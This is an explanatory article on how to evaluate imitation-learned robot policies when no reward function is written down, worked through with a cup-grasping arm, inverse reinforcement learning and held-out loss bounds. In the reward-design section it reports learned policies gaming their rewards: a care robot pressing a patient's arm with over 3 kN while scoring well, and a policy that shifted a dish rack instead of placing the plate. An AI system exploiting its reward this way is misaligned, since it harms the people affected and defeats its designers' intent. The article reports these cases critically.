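# Evaluating a learned policy when the reward function is unknown

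## Policies, rewards and tasks with no written reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of somebody performing it. Roboticists rely on it because people can often show a machine what they want long before they can program it. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the machine observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. People usually evaluate a policy by the total reward it earns over time. This is difficult for policies learned by imitation, because people tend to use imitation learning for tasks where nobody has written down the reward.

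One example can illustrate most of the definitions. A robot arm has to grasp and lift a cup from a table.

### The cup task as a decision problem

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state *s*, which here includes the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cup and how full it is. The policy, written π, selects an action *a*, such as a target angle for every joint, and the state changes. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. On a real arm, the policy receives camera images and joint readings instead of the full state, but the definitions still apply.

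A trial, also called a "rollout" or "episode", is one run of the policy from start to finish. Each trial produces a trajectory, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines as an ordered list of state–action pairs. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the policy should reproduce, and the demonstrator's trajectories are the training data. The estimated policy is the one that a learning method produces from this data, and it is the policy being evaluated.

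The reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives a number to each state and action according to how good it is for the task. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, offer the example of a reward that is large for stable grasps and small for unstable ones. Adding up the rewards over a trial gives the return of that trial, and averaging over many trials gives the expected return:

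J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight, so a reward *t* steps into the trial is multiplied by γᵗ. For trials of fixed length, people sometimes leave the discount out, which is the same as setting γ to 1. E is the average over everything that varies between trials, such as where the cup starts, how it slips against the fingers, and any randomness in the policy.

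Small choices in this formula can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the cup reaches the right height and 0 at every other step. A hasty policy lifts the cup at step 50 in six trials out of ten and knocks it over in the rest. A careful policy lifts it every time, but only at step 200. With γ = 0.99, the hasty policy has an expected return of about 0.36 and the careful one about 0.13. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 0.57 and 0.82, so the careful policy ranks higher. The reward function and the behaviour of both policies are the same in the two calculations, so the ranking depends on someone's choice of how much speed matters.

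### Why the cup reward is hard to write

A reward for the cup task can be very short. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) improved policies for a real arm with a multi-fingered hand by training them in simulation. Their reward for the Cup Grasp task has one task-specific term, which gives 10 points for lifting the cup to a height of 0.20 m. Two small penalties, used in all their tasks, discourage fast joint movement and abrupt changes of command.

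This formula is reasonable for a cup in a laboratory, but its omissions start to matter when the cup holds hot coffee and there are people in the room. The height condition treats a firm grip around the body of the cup the same as a precarious hold on the rim. It doesn't account for spilling, how hard the fingers squeeze, or a person reaching across the table at the wrong moment. A designer could add a term for each of these, though some need a sensor the arm may not have. Every term also needs a weight, so the designer would have to decide, for example, how many seconds of delay are as bad as spilling a spoonful of coffee. Few people have an answer ready, but the reward can't be calculated without one.

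The weights in published reward functions can be arbitrary. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) uses a reward for an arm that moves a bottle to a target. At every step, the reward subtracts 0.05 times the remaining distance and a term that grows with the arm's speed. Dropping the bottle or moving the obstacle subtracts 2,000 and ends the trial. If the distances are in metres, an arm that hovers 0.3 m from the target loses 0.015 per step, so the penalty for one drop equals that for roughly 130,000 steps of hovering. That ratio may be right for the task, but it seems more likely that the 2,000 was just chosen to mean "very bad". A sample of reward code in *AnyTask* (2025), a framework that generates tasks and training data for robots, adds 100 when the robot is grasping the object and 10,000 when it has also lifted it past a threshold. Round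 numbers like these can work well for training, but they are a poor basis for judging how good a policy is.

Leaving a term out is also risky, because a method that searches for high reward may find behaviour the designer never pictured. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, describes a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg. Contact force is hard to judge from video, so a person watching the recording could easily miss the problem. Yu and colleagues report another case, from a rival method that they tested. The task was to put a plate in a dish rack, but in simulation the policy learned to shift the rack until its centre was close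 enough to the success region, with the plate still outside it.

In practice, designers arrive at a usable reward by trial and error. They write one, train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that eight research groups, when asked, described how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had tuned the reward by hand until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Their real standard was evidently their own judgement of the driving, and they adjusted the formula to fit it. Of the ten papers that the study examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length.

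Language models now write reward code too, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. But five of the six published methods it compares revise their rewards using a benchmark score, which exists only where somebody has already decided what counts as doing well. A task like the cup has no such score, and language models have a weaker record without that feedback. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. Even with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the model often wrote one that was no better aligned with it than when it had no description.

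An all-or-nothing reward like the height condition can make training hard, because a learner rarely succeeds by chance and so gets little to learn from, but this doesn't matter when evaluating a finished policy. The condition's usefulness for evaluation depends on how much it leaves out, which in turn depends on where the arm will work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with certain situations in mind. If the designer tested the height condition on empty mugs, it gives some evidence of what they want with mugs, but it may go badly wrong in a new situation, such as lifting a full paper cup.

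### Learning from demonstrations instead

Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward. Osa and colleagues contrast games such as Go, which have an unambiguous score, with driving and knot-tying, where an expert can show good behaviour but would struggle to define a reward for it. Picking up the cup is like knot-tying in this respect. A person steers the arm by remote control and picks up the cup without spilling, while a computer records the demonstration. Yu and colleagues collected 100 such demonstrations for Cup Grasp. For *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations of a small arm putting a ball in a basket. Each recording held the images from two cameras, the positions of six joints and the commands sent to them, 30 times a second, but no rewards. Such recordings reflect the demonstrator's concern for the coffee, or for the person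 across the table, only to the extent that it shaped the movements.

Two families of methods turn such recordings into a policy.

Behaviour cloning treats the problem as ordinary prediction. Each recorded moment becomes a training example, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. The learning method then adjusts the policy's internal parameters θ to make the total error over the recorded pairs as small as possible:

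minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(a, π_θ(s)), summed over all recorded pairs (s, a)

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the predicted action moves away from the recorded one. For a robot arm, it might be the squared difference between the two sets of joint angles. The loss does not measure whether the robot lifts the cup. The method is old, simple and often effective. In the late 1980s, ALVINN, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, used it to steer a vehicle from camera images with a network that had a single hidden layer of five units. A well-known weakness is compounding error, in which small mistakes grow during a trial as each one leads to situations the training data did not cover. A policy that appears to imitate the demonstrations closely may also fail at the task. The policies that Yu and colleagues trained on real demonstrations, before any practice in simulation, succeeded in 37.8%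 of trials on average across eight tasks.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator was acting at least roughly to maximise some reward function, and tries to work out which one. Many of the algorithms start from a guess at the reward, find a policy that scores well under it, and compare the policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. They then change the reward so that the demonstrations score better than the policy, and repeat the process until the policy's behaviour is hard to tell apart from the demonstrations. The output is a reward function and a policy that scores well under it. The reward function is a loose estimate, since many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations.

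Osa and colleagues suggest choosing between cloning a policy and inferring a reward by asking which describes the behaviour more compactly. For a four-legged robot crossing rough ground, a reward that scores the stability of each foothold carries over to new terrain, while a copied sequence of steps would not. Manipulation tends to favour cloning, because the features a reward should depend on are hard to extract from a scene. A robot arm that grasps cups is therefore quite likely to run on a cloned policy, trained without any reward, even an estimated one.

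### What an evaluation is for

People evaluate a policy at different stages of a project, and an evaluation that is adequate at one stage can be useless at another.

Most evaluation happens during development, when the aim is to pick one policy from many candidates. Each combination of training settings produces its own series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at intervals. Cowling's study included 70 training runs with ten saved checkpoints each. Every trial on the real arm took minutes of his attention and a reset by hand, and ten trials for each of the 700 checkpoints would have meant 7,000 trials. He ran 930 in his main analysis, on 82 checkpoints. A quicker substitute for real trials is therefore attractive. It only has to rank the candidates correctly, or at least put the best one near the top, so it doesn't matter if it overestimates all of them equally.

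Comparing learning methods is harder because the methods differ in kind. The measure has to mean the same thing for each method, and a method's own training loss often doesn't. The four types of policy in Cowling's study minimise different quantities, and Cowling warns that their losses cannot be compared. Testing the methods on the same tasks is fairer. Yu and colleagues did this with eight tasks and reported that practice in simulation raised the average success rate from 37.8% to 89.9%, while the best rival method reached 59.5%. A gap that wide would probably remain even if the measurements were fairly imprecise.

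Ranking policies is not enough to decide whether to deploy one around people, since the best of ten may still be dangerous. The decision requires an estimate of absolute performance under the conditions of actual use, and some idea of the consequences of failure. A success rate of 89.9% leaves about one failure in ten. Many owners would accept that if a failure knocked over an empty cup, but not if it spilled scalding coffee in somebody's lap, even though the success rate is the same in both cases. The real Cup Grasp evaluation used 15 trials and varied the cup's position along only one axis. That can be adequate for ranking methods that all face the same placements, but it gives little idea of how the arm would handle a cup near the edge of the table, and none of how it would behave with a child standing next to it.

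No commonly used measure serves all of these purposes, and researchers have been slow to settle on any. In 2018, Osa and colleagues listed the choice of metric as an open question in imitation learning. Six years later, Gavenski and colleagues found that evaluation was still so little standardised that it was difficult to compare methods meaningfully.

If the reward function *r* were known, much of the evaluation would be routine. An engineer could estimate the expected return, J(π), by running the policy many times, adding up the discounted rewards in each trial and taking the average. The engineer could use that estimate to rank checkpoints, compare methods and, if the trials were run under realistic conditions, help decide whether to deploy the policy. Trials are expensive but possible, and the computer can log the observations and actions in each one, but without *r* the engineer cannot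 turn the log into a score. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines imitation learning as a setting where the learner has demonstrations from an expert and does not know the reward function. In the cup task, the engineer who has to judge the policy does not know it either, and so cannot calculate the J(π) that the policy should maximise.

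## Why the expected return cannot be computed without the reward function

Rearranging the formula for J(π) separates how a policy behaves, which trials can measure, from how good that behaviour is, which they can't.

### Visits times rewards

At step *t* of a trial, the policy has some probability of being in state *s* and taking action *a*. Multiplying that probability by *r*(*s*, *a*), and adding up over all states and actions, gives the expected reward at that step. Adding up over the steps, with the discount, gives the expected return. The two sums can go in either order, and doing the one over time first gives:

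d_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with π choosing the actions

J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

The new quantity, d_π(*s*, *a*), is the discounted number of times per trial that the policy visits state *s* and takes action *a* there. It is a version of the policy's state distribution. For the hasty policy described earlier, with γ = 0.99, the discounted visits to the moment of lifting are 0.6 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Only that moment earns a reward, which is 1, so the return is also about 0.36. A different reward function would multiply the same visits by different numbers.

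Trials are enough to estimate d_π. Each time the policy visits *s* and takes *a*, at some step *t*, the computer adds γᵗ to a tally for that pair, and at the end it divides each tally by the number of trials. Suppose the engineer does this for a policy, Policy A, and finds that it lifts the cup cleanly in 60% of trials and lifts it with a spill in the other 40%. If the only reward comes at the end of the trial and there is no discount, then

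J(A) = 0.6 × r(clean lift) + 0.4 × r(lift with a spill)

Another thousand trials would make the 0.6 and the 0.4 more precise, but would leave the two rewards as unknown as before.

Not knowing the reward also makes it harder to decide what to count. A real arm passes through far too many states to tally each one, so the engineer has to group them. With the Cup Grasp reward from Yu and colleagues, the engineer could record only the height of the cup and how the joints move. If the formula is unknown, the engineer has to guess whether the tilt of the cup or the pressure of the fingers will also matter. Nobody can count spills later if the log doesn't record them.

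### Estimators that need reward values

The usual estimate of the expected return is the average over trials described earlier, known as a Monte Carlo average. With *n* trials and a return of Gᵢ in trial *i*, it is:

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) in trial i

This avoids counting visits to every state, because each trial visits states about as often as the policy tends to. But every term in Gᵢ contains a reward, so the engineer can't calculate even one Gᵢ without reward values.

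Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from trials that another policy produced. This is appealing for a robot, since the engineer could in principle judge a new policy from old recordings without moving the arm. A standard method is importance sampling. If a policy *b* produced the recordings, each recorded trial gets a weight that depends on how much more likely the new policy π was to choose the same actions:

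wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

The symbol Π means the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together. The cup and the arm respond with the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel out of the weight.

Suppose that *b* grasped the cup by the handle in half the recorded trials and by the rim in the other half, while the new policy would choose the handle 90% of the time. The handle trials get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the rim trials 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so that each grasp counts as often as the new policy would choose it. If handle trials have an average return of 1 and rim trials 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.95. Without the returns, the engineer knows only that the answer is 0.9 times one unknown number plus 0.1 times another.

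Importance sampling is also difficult with demonstrations because a human demonstrator's action probabilities are unknown, so the engineer has to estimate *b*. The weights can also become extreme. Ten seconds of recording at 30 steps a second contains 300 steps, and a ratio of 1.1 at each step produces a weight of more than two trillion. Even with perfect weights, the estimate would still require Gᵢ.

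Simulators and learned value functions don't remove the need for a reward function. A simulator generates more states and actions, which still need rewards. A value function predicts the return from each state onwards. It is usually trained so that its prediction matches the reward at the current step plus the discounted prediction for the next state, which requires knowing the reward at each step.

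### A formula, ratings or neither

How serious the problem is depends on what the engineer does have.

Sometimes the reward formula is known, as in most simulated benchmarks. A computer can then score any number of trials, including old ones, as long as the logs contain the formula's inputs. Researchers often study imitation learning under these conditions. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that this is odd, because a developer who had a reward describing the task could train the policy on it directly and would not need imitation.

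In other tasks nobody can write the formula, but a person can watch each trial and score it, or a sensor can record whether the cup ended up on the shelf. The engineer can use these values as Gᵢ and average them. If they reflect how good each trial really was, the average is a sound estimate of the expected return, even if the rater can't explain the scores. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 25 independent trials the standard error is at most 0.1. Averaging tends to cancel the rater's random mistakes, but not a consistent tendency to overlook small spills.

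The engineer doesn't need to recover the formula for this to work. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even the exact return of every possible trial would not fully determine how the reward is divided among the steps. The remaining possible divisions all give each trial the same return, so the average is the same too.

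The disadvantage of ratings is that each one covers a single trial. A formula can score a new policy's trials with almost no extra work, but a rater has to watch them. Ten trials for each of Cowling's 700 checkpoints would take nearly 39 hours to rate at 20 seconds apiece, plus the time needed to run them. Hussenot and colleagues note that a developer might have to do without even a success signal because it may be unavailable, cost too much, or bias the choice of policy. For example, a rater working from video would probably favour a smooth, confident movement and might not notice that the fingers were crushing the cup.

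An engineer who has neither a formula for the reward nor ratings has only the logs of the policy's own trials and the demonstrations. The demonstrations may not contain the missing information, even though the demonstrator presumably had some idea of what counts as good.

### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the demonstrator's behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that it is large. They called this problem degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an extreme example, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that sweeps a cup off the table.

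Two sensible reward functions can fit the same demonstrations and still rank policies differently, so the problem remains even if we exclude the zero reward, which nobody would choose.

Suppose the demonstrator always lifts the cup without spilling. Reward 1 gives 1 for a clean lift, 0.8 for a lift with a spill and 0 for no lift. It might suit someone moving cups of water around a sink, where a spill hardly matters. Reward 2 differs only in giving −1 for a lift with a spill. It might suit someone serving hot coffee, who would rather the arm left the cup alone than spilled it. Policy A is the policy described earlier, and Policy B never spills but fails to lift the cup in 20% of trials.

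| | Clean lift | Lift with a spill | No lift | Return under Reward 1 | Return under Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Policy A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Policy A scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 under Reward 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20 under Reward 2. Policy B scores 0.80 under both. So A is better under Reward 1, and B is better under Reward 2. The demonstrator gets the highest possible return under both rewards, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which reward is right. Recording more demonstrations would not help, because they would all show clean lifts.

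Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out the general condition a reward must meet for a demonstrator to be optimal. Each state *s* can be assigned any number Ψ(*s*) as its value. For every action that is optimal in *s*, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state must equal Ψ(*s*) on average. For every other action, this average total must be smaller than Ψ(*s*). The demonstrator is optimal whether the total falls short by 0.001 or by a million, but an engineer needs the size of that shortfall to know how bad a mistake is.

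The recipe assumes that the demonstrations show which actions are optimal in every state. Real demonstrations cover only the states that the demonstrator visits, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that the rewards elsewhere are almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that leaving the demonstrated path must not become more attractive than staying on it. If the demonstrator never spills, for example, the rewards after a spill are almost unconstrained. An imperfect policy is likely to spend much of its time in states that the demonstrator never visits.

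Inverse reinforcement learning has succeeded despite this ambiguity because training requires less of a reward than evaluation does. Under either Reward 1 or Reward 2, a learner that finds the best policy will lift the cup cleanly every time, so either reward would work for training. But evaluation depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies, which the demonstrations don't determine.

Ng and Russell proposed narrowing the choice by preferring the reward that separates the demonstrator most sharply from other policies. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a rule of this kind would give 1 for a clean lift and −1 for everything else. Policy A would then score 0.20 and Policy B 0.60. B wins only because the rule treats a spill and a failed lift as equally bad, and nobody observed that they are. More recent work often avoids picking a single reward. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, Metelli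 and colleagues reframed the task in 2021 as computing the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. For the cup, that set contains both Reward 1 and Reward 2. The engineer could then look for bounds that hold for a class of rewards, or assign probabilities to the candidates, but either approach requires assumptions that the demonstrations don't supply.

### Changes that preserve the ranking

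Some ambiguity in the reward function is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a less obvious change, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, or potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

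r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s*′ is the next state. Over a whole trial, nearly all the added terms cancel. Step 0 adds γΦ(s₁), and step 1 subtracts Φ(s₁), which becomes γΦ(s₁) after discounting. The same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero after the trial ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so on average every policy's return changes by the same amount.

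Designers use shaping to speed up training. For the cup, Φ might be minus the distance from the hand to the cup, so that the arm gains reward by approaching and loses it by backing away. With no discount and a starting distance of 0.3 m, each trial gains a total of 0.3, however much the hand wanders. This holds even if the hand ends far from the cup, because the potential is set to zero at the last step. A bonus that lacks this structure can change the ranking of policies. If the arm earns 0.01 for every step it keeps moving, and trials can vary in length, a slow policy may rank above a fast one.

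A third harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a cup slips half the time when the fingers close on it, a reward of 1 for a firm hold and 0 for a slip gives the same expected return as 0.5 for each. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier proof that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and this redistribution turns one into the other.

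They also cite a result that if two rewards do not rank all policies alike, and neither gives every policy the same return, then the two rewards put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Reversals like that of A and B are therefore not peculiar to the numbers in the table, although the reversed pair may be one that no engineer would ever need to compare.

Harmless changes to the reward preserve the ranking of policies but can change their returns. If somebody multiplies Reward 1 by 100, Policy A scores 92 instead of 0.92, and a shaping term can shift both policies' scores up or down together. So a requirement such as "deploy only if the return is above 0.9" makes no sense until somebody has fixed the reward's scale and zero point. An engineer who has recovered the reward only up to these changes can pick the better policy but can't tell whether it meets the requirement.

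### Getting more from the demonstrator

In the clean lifts, the demonstrator never has to choose between a spill and a failed lift. A cup too full for anyone to lift without spilling might force that choice. If the demonstrator leaves it on the table, a failed lift must be better than a spill, which is enough to favour Policy B. If the demonstrator lifts it anyway, a spill is better than a failed lift, but either policy could still have the higher return. Suppose a clean lift is worth 1 and a failed lift 0. Policy A's return is then 0.68 if a spill is worth 0.2 and 0.92 if a spill is worth 0.8, while B's is 0.80 in both cases.

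In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that demonstrations can remove the ambiguity about the reward if the demonstrator acts on the same reward either with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The result also assumes that the demonstrator's choices include the kind of randomness produced by entropy regularisation. It can help researchers choose which demonstrations to collect, but it is hard to see how they could get a person to adopt a second discount factor.

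Asking a person directly may be easier, but the form of the question matters. Suppose a rater compares pairs of trials and consistently prefers a clean lift to a spill and a spill to no lift. This ordering is consistent with a spill worth 0.8 or 0.2, so it leaves A and B unranked. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note more generally that when outcomes involve chance, even error-free comparisons of single trials are not enough, because they show the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another.

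Comparisons between gambles do reveal how far apart outcomes are in reward. Both A and B lift the cup cleanly at least 60% of the time. In the remaining 40%, A always spills, while B is equally likely to lift cleanly or to leave the cup where it was. The engineer can therefore ask the rater to choose between a certain spill and a coin toss between a clean lift and no lift. A rater who prefers the spill should prefer Policy A, and one who prefers the coin toss should prefer Policy B. Knowing all of a person's preferences between such gambles would determine the reward up to changes that preserve the ranking of policies. In practice, people may find these questions strange and answer them inconsistently, but here one answer would be enough to choose between the two policies.

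### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far the demonstrator has been perfect, which real people aren't. Surprisingly, mistakes can make the reward easier to infer. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is:

P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × advantage of a in s)

The advantage is the return from taking *a* and then acting optimally, minus the best return available from *s*. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. If the model is right, the demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than trivial ones, so we can infer how bad a mistake is from how often it occurs.

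If the cup task is modeled as one choice among the three outcomes, with β = 5, a demonstrator following Reward 1 would spill in about 27% of demonstrations and fail to lift in about 0.5%. Under Reward 2, the demonstrator would spill in fewer than one in 20,000 and fail to lift in about 0.7%. A few dozen recordings would probably be enough to tell the two rewards apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that with unlimited data from such a demonstrator and a known β, the only remaining ambiguity is shaping and the redistribution of reward between results, so the data determine the ranking of all policies.

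However, all of this depends on the model of the person's mistakes. Someone steering a remote-controlled arm may spill because the controls lag or the cup is slippery. Under the model, those spills would be evidence that the person doesn't much mind spilling, and an engineer who trusted it would wrongly favour Policy A.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how the demonstrator goes wrong. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward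 is.

In the earlier example, we could infer from the demonstrations that a clean lift was at least as good as anything else. If the planner is unknown, we can't infer even that, because the demonstrator might want to spill the coffee and be bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about agents that know nothing about the reward. Whatever policy such an agent follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

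Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that a preference for simpler explanations would not rule out far-fetched ones like the coffee-spilling story. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If you reverse the reward in any reasonable explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is identical and the program is only slightly longer. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one of them, the reward is 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator did and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Evaluating a policy with that reward would just mean counting how often it copied the demonstrator.

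The argument about reversed rewards is convincing unless the programming language is rigged to make one favoured explanation very short, an exception the paper states. Its further claim, that reasonable explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, is less secure. The paper presents this claim as a conjecture and supports it with examples, such as the difficulty of specifying exactly how strongly an irrelevant number influences what somebody will pay for chocolate or wine.

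Another reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't get them from observation alone. They think a small number might be enough, combined with data, to infer a person's goals.

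Later research has mostly tried to find workable assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts. Shah and colleagues learned the model of the demonstrator and the reward in separate steps, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues tested many models of human error from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors can shrink as the model improves. This suggests that an observer can make progress without a perfect account of human irrationality, though the progress may not be steady. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on wrong assumptions about which options the demonstrator had, which in some cases are catastrophic. Such mistakes are easy to make with remote control,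 where an algorithm might conclude that the demonstrator dislikes grasping cups by the handle when the controls didn't allow it.

In the cup example, the engineer has more to go on than behaviour. Somebody presumably asked the demonstrator to lift the cup without spilling, and it is reasonable to assume the demonstrator was trying to do so. This rules out a reward for spilling coffee and a reward of zero everywhere. The instruction makes a clean lift the best outcome, but it doesn't specify whether a spill is better or worse than leaving the cup on the table. It is therefore compatible with both Reward 1 and Reward 2, so the engineer still can't choose between Policy A and Policy B.

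## Loss on held-out demonstrations: what it measures and what it guarantees

Engineers who can't score a policy's trials usually check how closely it copies the demonstrator by measuring its held-out loss, which is its prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training. This requires neither a reward function nor running the robot, so they can do it for every checkpoint. Under some conditions, the held-out loss also bounds how far the policy's return can fall below the demonstrator's, but the bound is often too loose to be useful.

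### Calculating the loss

Before training, the engineer sets aside some of the demonstrations, say 25 out of a set of 225 like Cowling's. The learning method trains a policy on the other 200. For each recorded moment in the 25, the computer then gives the policy the images and joint readings and compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's. The robot never carries out the policy's action. The next input is always the next recorded moment, so the test never includes a situation that the policy caused.

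The engineer has to set aside whole demonstrations rather than random moments. At 30 moments a second, neighbouring moments are nearly identical, so a random split would leave a near copy of almost every test moment in the training data, and a policy that had only memorised the recordings would get a low loss. For the same reason, 25 demonstrations of 300 moments each provide fewer than 7,500 independent tests. A policy that misjudges an unusual cup position will probably be wrong for much of that demonstration, so the precision of the loss depends more on the number of demonstrations than on the number of moments. If the engineer uses the loss to choose among hundreds of checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint's loss will tend to be a little too low, because it was selected partly by chance. Measuring its loss on a further set of unused demonstrations would give a fairer estimate.

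Osa and colleagues list five loss functions for behaviour cloning. The guarantees below mostly involve three ways of scoring the policy's actions over *N* held-out moments:

Classification error = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π(sᵢ) ≠ aᵢ]

Squared action error = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Classification error is the share of moments at which the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. (The bracket is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.) It suits a robot with a short list of commands, such as "open the fingers" and "close the fingers", but it treats all mismatches alike, whether the policy closes the fingers slightly late or opens them in mid-air. It is useless when actions are continuous, because a joint angle of 41.31 degrees counts as an error if the demonstrator chose 41.30. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer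 and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a case in which a learner can get arbitrarily close to the right function, given enough exact examples, and still have an expected classification error of 100%.

Squared action error depends on the size of a mistake but not on when it happens. Suppose one policy is 1 degree off in one joint at all 300 moments of a demonstration. Another is 10 degrees off in that joint at the three moments when the fingers close on the cup, and perfect otherwise. Both have an average squared error of 1 for that joint, but the second seems much more likely to drop the cup. Minimizing squared error can also produce an action that no demonstrator would take. If demonstrators pass a bottle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the action with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which takes the arm into the bottle.

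Log loss applies to policies that output probabilities, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A policy that gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 for that action, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. But log loss doesn't depend on how the policy distributes the remaining probability. If a policy gives 0.9 to the demonstrator's grasp, its loss is the same whether the other 0.1 goes to an equally good grasp or to knocking the cup over. With continuous actions, π(*a* | *s*) is a probability density whose value changes when the units change from degrees to radians, so log losses are only meaningful in comparison with others computed in the same units.

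### Why a good copy keeps the demonstrator's return

None of these formulas contains a reward, but a low loss can still be evidence about return. If a policy acts exactly as the demonstrator does in every state the demonstrator visits, it has the same state distribution and so earns the same return, whatever the reward function is. For example, a perfect copy of the demonstrator who always lifts the cup cleanly would score 1.00 under both Reward 1 and Reward 2, so the engineer wouldn't have to know which was right.

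Learned policies copy the demonstrator imperfectly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that imitation breaks the usual assumption in prediction that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so its errors compound. They show that the resulting bound on lost performance grows with the square of the task's length.

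Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result in terms of costs. A cost is a reward turned upside down, and here each step costs between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). The trial lasts *T* steps, and ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Held-out classification error is an estimate of ε. Then:

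expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

This holds for any cost function within those limits, so nobody has to specify one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes results of this kind as "reducing" imitation to supervised learning, because they turn a guarantee about prediction into a guarantee about performance.

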